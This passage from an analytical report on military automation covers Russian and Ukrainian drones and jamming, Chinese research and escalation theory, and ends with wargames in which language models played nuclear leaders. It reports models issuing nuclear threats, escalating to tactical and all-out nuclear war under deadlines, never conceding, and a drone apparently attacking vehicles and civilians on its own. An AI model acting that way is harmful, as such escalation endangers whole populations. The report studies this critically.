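| Genetic search | 30.7 minutes | 93.79% |
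| Trained neural network | 0.25 seconds | 93.94% |

The network was about 6,000 times as fast as one older method and 7,400 times as fast as the other, with practically the same coverage. Part of the gain may come from hardware, since the network ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on an ordinary one. The times also exclude training the network.

These results come from simulations in which the jammers stayed still in known positions. In a war, crews would first have to find the jammers and later drive the radars into place. If that drive takes an hour, cutting the calculation from 30.7 minutes to a quarter of a second makes the calculation and drive together 1.5 times as fast. The software would help more if jammers moved every 20 minutes, because the older methods would not finish before the jammers moved again. The researchers leave moving jammers to future work.

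The paper is better evidence about how easily a rival could copy this kind of software than about how it would perform in combat. The team used a published learning method and an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card released in 2020. Either the United States or China would therefore find it hard to protect a lead in such software.

### Russian command software

Russia began work in the early 2000s on a single automated system to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes two decades of standards and prototypes that never produced such a system at scale. A version for front-line units appeared in a 2016 exercise but had unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming.

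A much smaller tool called Glaz/Groza has done better. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. The Glaz app works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates how a gun crew should aim. When the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS reports that the tool cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, though it does not say how many strikes that figure is based on. Developers built the tool in 2023, and by August 2025 it was in fairly wide use.

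In early 2025, Russian military scholars put their forces one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which already managed drones through a battlefield system called Delta. Russia's answer is Svod, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sources on one map. C2COE, NATO's centre for command and control, considers Svod's purpose very similar to Delta's. According to 112.ua's *Russia's 'Svod' AI System*, Russia planned to give Svod to its first units in April 2026 and to every branch by September. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, points out that jamming and poor data could limit the system's usefulness.

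CSIS blames Russia's slow progress more on organisation than on technology. For example, state institutes still gather requirements through paper questionnaires, and several bodies share responsibility for the data. Russian commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time preparing, presenting and approving documents. By the speed-up formula, making this paperwork instant would make planning at least 2.2 times as fast. The Russian military considers its text-handling AI experimental, but the technology may improve quickly because civilian engineers already adapt language models developed abroad that anyone can download.

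Less is known about automation in Russian electronic warfare. The Russian news site www1.ru reported in *Видят даже спутники* (2023) that a truck-mounted system called Bylina finds and classifies targets, chooses a jamming method and gives orders to jamming stations, but it cited no independent test.

Sanctions have not kept Russia from getting AI hardware. American companies made more than half of the 705 AI-related components identified in recovered Russian drones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Sokolov argues in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russia lags years behind in developing AI but uses smuggled chips to field crude automation on an industrial scale.

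### Jammers and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test of how long an advantage lasts, because both sides have spent years responding to each other's changes. Much of the contest involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by live video.

In 2023 most of these drones received their commands on two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so jammer operators knew which frequencies to target. A Russian unit claimed that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones in its area missed, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit had reason to exaggerate, and it blamed distance and terrain for some of the misses.

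Drone makers then changed frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, found that by 2024 and 2025 drones were using frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads its power over that whole range puts only about a nineteenth as much into each megahertz as an equally powerful jammer covering 868 to 915 megahertz. Armies therefore needed many more jammers, and Molloy reports that they still did not have enough to cover the whole range along the front.

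In spring 2024 Russia began using drones that receive commands through a hair-thin optical fibre instead of by radio, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The drones unreel the fibre behind them as they fly. Jammers have no effect on it, but it adds weight and can snag. Kyiv at first saw no need for such drones, but they went on to play an important part in Russia's successes in its Kursk region.

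Ukraine's drone forces presented their own fibre spool in late February 2025, but in July The Moscow Times (2025) reported that production was still at an early stage. Ukrainian manufacturers had relied on spools from China, which was reportedly restricting drone exports to Ukraine while still supplying Russia. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) showed that Ukrainian brigades were flying fibre-optic drones by August. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, nevertheless conceded that Russia led in both number and range, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). A Ukrainian platoon commander near Kharkiv told UNITED24 Media that fibre-optic drones made up 20 to 30 per cent of Russian sorties in his area in October, and that some other units saw more than half.

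Ukrainian soldiers also found a counter that required no new drone. In bright sunlight, they could see the fibres and follow them back to the Russian pilots. This stopped working in the busiest areas after Russia flew more drones, which left too many old fibres on the ground, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Found a Way to Beat Russia's Unjammable Drones*.

Russia copied Ukraine's organisation of drone units faster than Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drones. At the end of 2024 Ukraine expanded its Drone Line, a group of five drone regiments and brigades meant to extend the zone drones could strike from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the front. By summer 2025 a Russian army had a scheme of the same name, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). The Russian version divided 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors and assigned drone crews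 to each. By the end of the summer it had spread to a whole group of armies, which had about 1,700 drone crews by autumn. Russia narrowed the gap with Ukraine but did not break through.

| Innovation | First side to use it | Rival's response | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider range of control frequencies | Both, from 2024 | More jammers, still with gaps in coverage | More than a year |
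| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, spring 2024 | Ukrainian brigades using them by August 2025, in smaller numbers | 15 to 17 months |
| Drone Line | Ukraine, late 2024 | Russian version in summer 2025 | 6 to 9 months |
| Software to manage drones | Ukraine | Svod, due to reach units from April 2026 | 18 to 24 months, by Russian estimates in early 2025 |

These delays are approximate, because some units had new equipment before journalists saw it. Quicker decisions in battle would not have shortened any of them. Ukraine took months to recognise that it needed fibre, then more months to make it. Production also delayed jammers, while Russia's software depended on organisation and training. Training can be quick once a tool exists. For example, one Russian school teaches Glaz/Groza in ten days.

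Production can also change quickly in wartime. Molloy reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. She says new ideas now spread in weeks. An army may still need a year to make enough of a countermeasure, even if it thinks of one in a week.

### Why jamming pushes forces to automate

A drone that needs its pilot until the moment of impact becomes useless when a jammer cuts the link. If pilots hit 60 per cent of their targets when the link holds, but jamming breaks it on 70 per cent of flights, only 18 per cent of the drones hit. Software that takes over when the link breaks would add nothing without jamming. In this example, if the software hits 30 per cent of the time, it raises the total to 39 per cent, more than double, although it is only half as accurate as a pilot.

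Forces have a reason to automate even if the machine is no faster than a person and makes worse choices, because it can keep working without a link to its operator. Once the operator of Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, selects a target, a simple vision system follows the moving, high-contrast shape if the signal fails. The system does not identify whether the shape is a tank or a bus. Early models reportedly cost about $300, and Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. By contrast, CSIS found no evidence that Kronshtadt, a Russian company that had promised sophisticated drone swarms since 2021, ever fielded them.

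Another Russian drone, the V2U, has gone further. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for contact with an operator, but the ones it intercepted in October and November had none, so there was no control signal to jam. The later ones carried an Nvidia computer and image-recognition software that could choose targets, and they navigated without GPS. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

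The same analysis describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. It treats this as the drones' own decision, but that is less certain than the later evidence. V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

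The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have made the best-known argument that automation will not give either side a lasting advantage. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters.

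"Prediction and Judgment" (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that when prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, because a force that can make a million predictions needs to know which ones to act on. This gives the enemy more reason to attack both.

A simple rule makes the distinction clearer. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, *B* the benefit of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm from hitting something else. Firing is worthwhile if:

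*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Software estimates *p*, but people have to set *B* and *C*. If *B*, the value of destroying a launcher, is 1 and *C*, the harm done by a mistaken strike, is 9, the force should fire when it is more than 90 per cent sure, so an estimate of 95 per cent is enough. Suppose the enemy then moves its launchers in vehicles that look like buses, so a mistaken strike could hit a real bus and *C* rises to 49. The threshold becomes 98 per cent and an estimate of 95 per cent no longer justifies a strike, so the enemy has prevented the attack without interfering with the software or speeding up its own operations.

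Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where data is plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. They think automation is most dangerous where the goal is clear but the data is poor, because the machine will hit the wrong target with high confidence. An enemy that learns what a system does well will "attempt to change the problem", so they predict longer and less decisive wars. The war in Ukraine fits that prediction, though there are other explanations for its course, such as the size of both armies and their shortages of ammunition.

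Russia and Ukraine each attack what the other's drones depend on. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that Russian drones systematically look for Ukrainian jammers, radars, command posts and drone pilots. Even excellent software does not help a pilot once a Russian drone has found them.

### Making a fast system act on an error

A rival can use deception to distort the data that automated systems rely on. Russian forces have long used deception, including "reflexive control", which means feeding opponents information that leads them to choose what Russia wants. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how Russia has combined this tradition with AI and electronic warfare.

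Suppose 100 drones approach an air defence battery. Twenty are armed, and the other 80 are decoys with small reflectors that make them look larger on radar. The battery's software flags 90 per cent of the armed drones and 10 per cent of the decoys, which gives 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones. The enemy then improves the decoys until the software flags half of them. False alarms then rise to 40, which is 69 per cent of all alarms.

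The faster a battery fires, the more missiles it wastes on decoys before its crew notices. If it fires automatically every two seconds and the crew takes a minute to notice, it has fired 30 missiles and wasted about 21. A crew that approved one shot every 30 seconds would have wasted one or two in that minute, but it would let most of the armed drones through if they all arrived within a few minutes. Automatic fire is still the better choice when the battery has plenty of missiles and the drones are dangerous. Decoys make it a worse choice because they use up missiles that cost more than the decoys do.

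Even real drones can deplete a defender's missile stocks. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports RUSI research, says Russia is firing surface-to-air missiles faster than it can make them, particularly short-range ones. By one measure its defences still work well, since only about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets.

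Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. If one battery fires at a decoy, every other battery running the same program would probably fire at it too, whereas human crews might reach different conclusions. The error then continues until engineers correct the program.

Deception is also difficult. A decoy that fools radar may not give off the right heat or radio signals, so a system that compares several sensors is harder to fool. The PLA has requested software to recognise camouflaged people and to combine images from different sources. An enemy also has to know roughly how the software classifies targets, and may be able to learn this only by watching the software in combat.

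### How much judgement machines have taken over

Goldfarb and Lindsay published their essay in 2020 and developed its argument in an academic article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They had in mind software that classifies images or forecasts outcomes. They thought people could automate judgement only by specifying in advance what to do in each kind of case, which is rarely possible in war.

Language models have weakened that argument. A commander can now write guidance in ordinary English, and a model can apply it to cases the guidance doesn't cover. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, for example, the best software produced workable plans twice as often as people did, on a task that involved weighing risks and priorities as well as predicting. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected militaries to need more people to exercise judgement, but the US Army's exercises with Maven suggest that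 a targeting cell can work with far fewer.

The V2U challenges them in a different way. They considered tasks like choosing targets from a small drone's camera risky to automate, because the data is poor. Russia appears to have automated this one anyway, because a drone that sometimes attacks the wrong thing was more useful to it than one that jammers could stop. In terms of the firing rule, Russian commanders set *C* very low. That was a human judgement, made once for every flight instead of separately for each target.

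The part of the argument about the enemy is more convincing. A model that can interpret a commander's guidance still depends on its data, so a convincing decoy will mislead it too. It may be better than older software at detecting oddities, such as a radar battery with no supply trucks, if it has the time and sensors to check, but checking would slow it down.

### Which leads could last

A new frequency, signal or algorithm usually gives only a brief advantage, because the rival can record the signal, capture the equipment or read the published research. An advantage that depends on someone else's product can end even sooner. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russian forces have been looking for alternatives to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to recreate the effects they achieved in January 2026 against Ukrainian supply lines.

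Better production and supply can sustain a longer lead. Russia stayed ahead in fibre-optic drones for more than a year, with help from Chinese manufacturers. Combat data could also give a lasting advantage, because a rival cannot buy it. In 2025 Russia began storing drone footage with the results of each strike and the pilot's ID number, and it uses this material to train both pilots and AI.

Organisation is probably the hardest thing to copy for China, which has not fought a major war since 1979. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argues that subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes AI will make up for officers whose decisions it doesn't trust, but software that learns from filtered reports will have the same gaps. Chinese experts also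 worry about the quality of military data and testing, as CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* found. Russia's progress since 2022 is a reason not to count on these weaknesses, since its army also began the war in Ukraine with a rigid command system.

The ability to keep adapting may be the most durable advantage. If one side introduces a new technique every six months and its rival needs four months to counter each one, the first side is ahead two-thirds of the time. That share falls to a sixth if the rival cuts its response to one month, however quickly the first side's jammers react in battle.

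Whether a lead is long enough also depends on how long the war lasts. A six-month lead is short in Ukraine, where the fighting is in its fifth year, but it would have outlasted the 38 days of American strikes on Iran. The United States and China have far fewer chances to study each other's wartime signals than Russia and Ukraine do. If they fought a short war, either could gain from a technique it had kept secret, because the other could not start working on a counter until it encountered the technique in battle.

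## Faster combat and unintended escalation

If a rival can match the speed of an automated military, neither side gains much advantage, but both have less time to correct a misunderstanding. Fighting could spread before leaders know what started it.

Governments sometimes escalate deliberately because they expect to gain from a wider war, but escalation can also be unintended. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Inadvertent escalation begins when one side acts intentionally but does not foresee the effect on the other. Chinese military writers, for example, discuss using limited force to warn an enemy off. If the United States mistook such a strike for the start of an invasion and hit back harder, the escalation would be inadvertent. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody intended, such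 as a drone firing at a ship because of a software fault.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes a 1985 definition from an office of the US Congress, under which weapons are destabilising if they add to the incentive to attack "before there is much time to collect reliable information".

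### Fear of losing to a first blow

A government may attack because it fears what will happen if it waits. Suppose it expects to lose 20 per cent of its forces if it starts the war and a larger share, *S*, if the enemy does. It puts the chance that the enemy is about to attack at *q*. Waiting then has an expected loss of *qS*, so striking first looks better when:

*q* > 20% / *S*

In a slow war, the side hit first might lose 40 per cent of its forces before it recovered, and its government would strike first only if it put the chance of an attack above 50 per cent. If automation lets the enemy's opening blow destroy 80 per cent, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. A government that put the chance at 35 per cent would therefore strike first only in the faster war.

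Each government also knows that the other faces the same calculation, so it has reason to raise its estimate of *q*. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The model leaves out the deaths and political damage that would result from starting an unnecessary war, and including them would raise the threshold.

Altmann and Sauer expect swarms of autonomous drones to strengthen the incentive to attack first. The drones could be cheap, would keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, and could attack from many directions at once. But automation can also reduce *S*. In the salvo example, one more interceptor per ship removed the whole benefit of firing first. Software that stops more incoming missiles would also reduce that benefit.

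The fear is most dangerous when a country thinks it could lose its nuclear weapons. Experts at RAND workshops in 2017 discussed how AI could help one country find another's missiles. Even a modest improvement "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security", according to their report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon until 2024, doubts that such an attack would be practical. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a mobile launcher can move while the attacker passes on its position and a weapon flies towards it. Submarines are even harder to track. The attacker would also need near-perfect results. If it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, independently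 of the others, five would survive on average, and it would destroy them all only about once in 200 attempts. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived.

This is a strong reason not to attack, but it may not reassure the defender, who does not know the attacker's odds of success. Altmann and Sauer argue that the possibility of such a strike would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work.

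### Automated systems that react to each other

In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the competitor's, and the second set its price slightly below the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent a round. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

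Altmann and Sauer illustrate what opposing weapons might do by pointing to this case and to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading helped drive down American share prices within minutes. They imagine two drone swarms close together during a crisis. One swarm's software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket and fires, and the other swarm fires back, all within seconds. The two militaries could not have tested this exchange beforehand, because neither would let the other try out its software.

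Whether a spiral develops depends on how strongly each side responds. If one side's software answers every act with one *a* times as strong, and the other side's software answers with one *b* times as strong, each full exchange multiplies the violence by *ab*. With *a* and *b* both at 1.1, violence grows more than tenfold in 13 exchanges. If *b* is 0.9 instead, *ab* is 0.99 and the violence slowly declines, so restraint by one side can be enough to prevent a spiral.

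Speed does not affect that calculation, only how long people have to intervene. Thirteen exchanges take 13 hours if each takes an hour, and 13 seconds if each takes a second. A fast system with a cautious rule could therefore be safer than a slow one with an aggressive rule, although people would have almost no chance to correct the fast system's rule if it were wrong.

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers for this purpose. In the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in trading of the main share-index futures gave buyers enough time to return and prices in that market to steady. ARI proposes a pause of the same length for weapons, but the trading pause worked because one exchange could stop all traders at once. Altmann and Sauer observe that no authority can do this to two countries at war.

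In the fastest exchanges between jammers and radars, both sides' systems already react without human involvement. In a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the Japanese security researcher Junichi Fukuda argues that this is unavoidable in electronic warfare but can raise the risk of escalation. Such an exchange is limited, because the most either side can achieve is to blind or evade the other. It becomes dangerous if someone connects the jammer's software to a weapon, for example by letting a missile battery fire automatically at whatever is jamming it. Automated spirals have occurred in financial markets, but nobody has documented one between two opposing militaries.

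### Too little time to signal restraint

Governments often limit a war by showing that they could do more and are choosing not to. The other side needs time to notice the restraint, believe it and respond. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offering terms took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. An attacker matching the pace of the first day of American strikes on Iran in 2026 would hit about 500 targets in that time.

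Messages travel faster now, but deciding what they mean still takes time. An automated system may also miss a signal. If a ship turns its radar off to show that it doesn't intend to fire, a jammer's software may record this as successful jamming.

A country can send a signal by handing control to a machine. Sacks describes a country that blockades a port with unmanned ships, programs them to fire at anything that comes within a set distance, and announces this to the enemy. If the enemy believes the announcement and the software works as described, the enemy knows exactly how close it can come, and neither side's leaders have to make a hurried choice. This is a reasonable argument that automation can deter, but it depends on both conditions. If the enemy thinks the announcement is a bluff, or the software misjudges the distance, the ships start a fight they were meant to prevent. Horowitz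 notes that nobody can see from outside how autonomous a weapon is, so the enemy has to take the owner's word for it.

Faster combat may not cause unintended escalation, because leaders decide whether to widen a war much more slowly than weapons act. A jammer may act in microseconds, but leaders usually take hours or days to decide whether to bomb a new country or a new kind of target, and they can use that time to talk. Automation removes that time only if it also takes the steps that leaders normally decide on. Losing time within a single battle could still do harm, because a few minutes of fighting may kill enough people to make restraint politically difficult.

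### Pressure on nuclear forces

Nuclear missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, depending on where the enemy launches them. A government that fears losing its own missiles can plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. It can also authorize local commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both plans make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but they also increase the risk that a mistake will start a nuclear war.

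Faster conventional war could make these plans more attractive. Horowitz explains that leaders may fear losing so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, and that people under such pressure tend to rely on quick intuition. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says North Korea's nuclear doctrine already provides for delegating launch authority.

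Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts find it increasingly hard to separate decisions about nuclear targets from decisions about conventional ones. If the same network handles both, an attack meant to slow conventional strikes could also cut a leader off from the nuclear forces.

Nuclear planners, however, have always had to consider losing a conventional war quickly. Horowitz argues that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. A country whose army collapses in three days instead of three weeks still has its missile submarines at sea. He makes an exception for command networks shared by conventional and nuclear forces, because an attacker could damage nuclear forces without intending to.

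### Jamming a system that warns of nuclear attack

Most jamming does not lead to shooting. A jammed receiver works again once the jammer stops, usually nobody dies, and the victim may not be sure who did it. North Korea has repeatedly jammed satellite navigation in South Korea since 2010 without a military response. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because of interference that Estonia blamed on Russia. Estonia protested the interference, and the airport introduced a way to land without satellite navigation.

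Temporary interference with navigation or ordinary communications is fairly safe, at least in peacetime. Interfering with a system that also warns of nuclear attack could be much more dangerous, even though the equipment also recovers. American infrared satellites, for example, detect the heat of missile launches both to warn of nuclear attack and to help defend against shorter-range conventional missiles. A radio jammer can't blind their infrared sensors, but it can disrupt the link that carries their data to the ground. Some ground radars also serve both purposes.

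Suppose that in a conventional war an aircraft meets a powerful long-range radar that is missing from its mission data file. The jammer's software correctly infers that the radar is helping to track the aircraft, and jams the radar. The aircraft gets through, but the other side's officers can no longer see part of the sky through which nuclear missiles might come. The attacker intended to protect one aircraft and did not know that the radar also served to warn of nuclear attack.

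The officers must now decide what the jamming means. Suppose that before the jamming they put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 per cent. They think an attacker would begin by jamming this radar 80 per cent of the time, and that an enemy with no nuclear plans would jam it 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack rises to 14 per cent. If the crisis had already raised their estimate to 10 per cent, the same jamming would raise it to 64 per cent.

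If harassment is so common that the enemy blinds the radar half of the time even when it plans nothing worse, a blinded radar raises the chance of an attack only from 10 to 15 per cent. Routine jamming makes each case less alarming, but it would also give a real attacker cover, because a government that has learned to ignore jamming might be slower to recognise when it signals an attack. Its officers may know this and doubt their own judgement that a case is harmless.

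Noise from a single jammer mainly obscures the direction it comes from, so a radar crew may be able to see that one aircraft is responsible. If satellites and neighbouring radars still work and show nothing, there is good reason to wait before responding. The danger is greatest when several warning systems fail together. An automated campaign against every radar in a region could cause such a failure without anyone planning it.

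Interference with a nuclear warning system does not always provoke a nuclear response. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's nuclear warning network. Damaging a radar is more serious than jamming it, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian officers had little reason to think that a nuclear attack was beginning. They might have interpreted the same attack by the United States very differently.

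Attackers can reduce the risk by programming their jammers not to target known warning radars. This rule protects only radars the software can recognise, and a radar may use unfamiliar signals in wartime. Attackers also have a motive to ignore the rule, because a radar that warns of nuclear missiles may also be helping to shoot down their aircraft.

### RAND's wargame

The best-known test of whether machine speed causes escalation is a wargame that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have large numbers of autonomous weapons. Lead author Yuna Huh Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was meant to test whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

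In the moves Fukuda's article recounts, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI that advised its commanders. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fire automatically. China watched the exercise but took no action.

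China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew. The game ended with the United States considering an attack on Chinese carriers.

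RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but several steps in Fukuda's account have other explanations as well. The Americans could not understand an AI's decision, and China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship carried little risk. The allies decided to sink the submarine in response to several hostile acts, and leaders without any AI might have made the same choice. The game is therefore better evidence that autonomous weapons can cause misunderstandings than that speed alone causes them.

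The allies mostly let people decide and put machines at risk, while China did more or less the reverse. RAND considers the allies' combination less likely to lead to escalation, but it left them reacting to China, which took the lead in deciding when to escalate.

RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often an outcome would occur. Different players might have ignored the blockade or attacked the fleet immediately. Wong claims only that such games can bring up possibilities nobody had thought to list.

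### More recent games, with people and with language models

In 2023, CSIS ran a wargame designed as an experiment, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis. CSIS told one group how much AI the rival used and left the other uncertain. In the first round, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and most players combined diplomacy or economic pressure with military steps.

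This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the test would more often than not have missed a difference even if 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other had chosen an option. The players also differed in what they knew about the rival's AI, but none had less time to decide. CSIS does show that experienced people look for ways to slow a crisis when they have the chance. In discussion, players also worried that the rival's automated warning systems might misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack.

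Most of the recent games use language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Nuclear threats occurred in 95 per cent of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). All-out nuclear war occurred three times.

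The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved in the game with and without a deadline, which is the result most relevant to speed. On the table's scale, 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| Share of games with tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

A deadline in these games set the turn on which the result became final, but it did not give the models less time to think about each move. The finding is therefore more relevant to the fear of losing by a fixed date than to hurried judgement. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, had about the same median peak with and without a deadline.

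Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. The opponent could not tell that this was a mistake. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when an accident replaced GPT-5.2's choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. A random error is far more dangerous when both sides are already near the top of the scale.

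None of the models made a concession. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation using wargames with people, offer a plausible reason in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). The models learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons so that their threats are believed.

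Critics' larger objection is that games between models show how models behave but reveal little about people. That objection holds if Payne's games are used to forecast a war between human leaders. The results still matter if officers ask a model for options in a crisis, because they may choose from the options it generates.

The best test of this is probably *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It gave eight models 76 nuclear crises, along with other scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and asked each question five times. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about the crises, depending on the model. Only 43 per cent of the questions got the same answer all five times. An officer in a hurry is unlikely to ask five times, and could get different advice from a colleague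 who asked the same question a minute later.

The advice can also depend on details that should not matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models the same history of nine rounds between two invented countries and changes only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese.

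In wargames, AI models have sometimes been more aggressive than human players and sometimes less. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But in a December 2024 Taiwan game described in NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team kept escalating while the AI team tried to limit the confrontation. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports simulations in which escalation often stayed limited and stalemate was the most common result. The results evidently depend heavily on the scenario and the model, and companies have released much more capable models since most of these games.

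Language models can also help researchers design games. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) tested whether an AI could play a realistic opponent in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. That could make it cheap to run the same crisis many times with human players. Researchers could then give half the players an hour for each decision and the other half five minutes, which would test the effect of speed far more directly than any of the games above.

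### Why leaders may keep control

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that governments will act against their own interests. Leaders want to decide whether a war escalates, and handing a nuclear decision to software would take that choice away. Armed forces also want weapons that work. Because there is no collection of real nuclear attacks to train on, software would have to learn to recognise one from simulations, which gives officers good reason to distrust it.

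His main prediction is that a country has more reason to risk using a faster but less reliable system if it doubts it could strike back after a nuclear attack. A country that is sure it could strike back can wait to see whether a warning is real, so it gains little from the extra speed. On this view, the United States, with many submarines at sea, should be cautious, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should be more tempted.

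The evidence fits Horowitz's argument fairly well. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker, has shown more interest in unmanned nuclear weapons, including a torpedo called Poseidon. But Horowitz says it is too early for firm evidence, and governments keep most of what they do with nuclear command secret.

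He also expects the danger to change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, and with experience their trust comes closer to matching how reliable the technology is. The risk to stability is greatest while people are overconfident, which could be now for some military uses of AI.

The argument is persuasive about governments deliberately handing nuclear launch to a machine, but less reassuring about conventional war. Horowitz accepts that the pace of conventional fighting could threaten stability even if every government were careful with its nuclear systems. A country that felt secure in peacetime might also feel much less secure in a crisis, after losing two warning radars and contact with a submarine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) similarly argues that governments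 are unlikely to delegate the launch decision, but that speed and miscalculation could still lead people into nuclear war.

### The night of 26 September 1983

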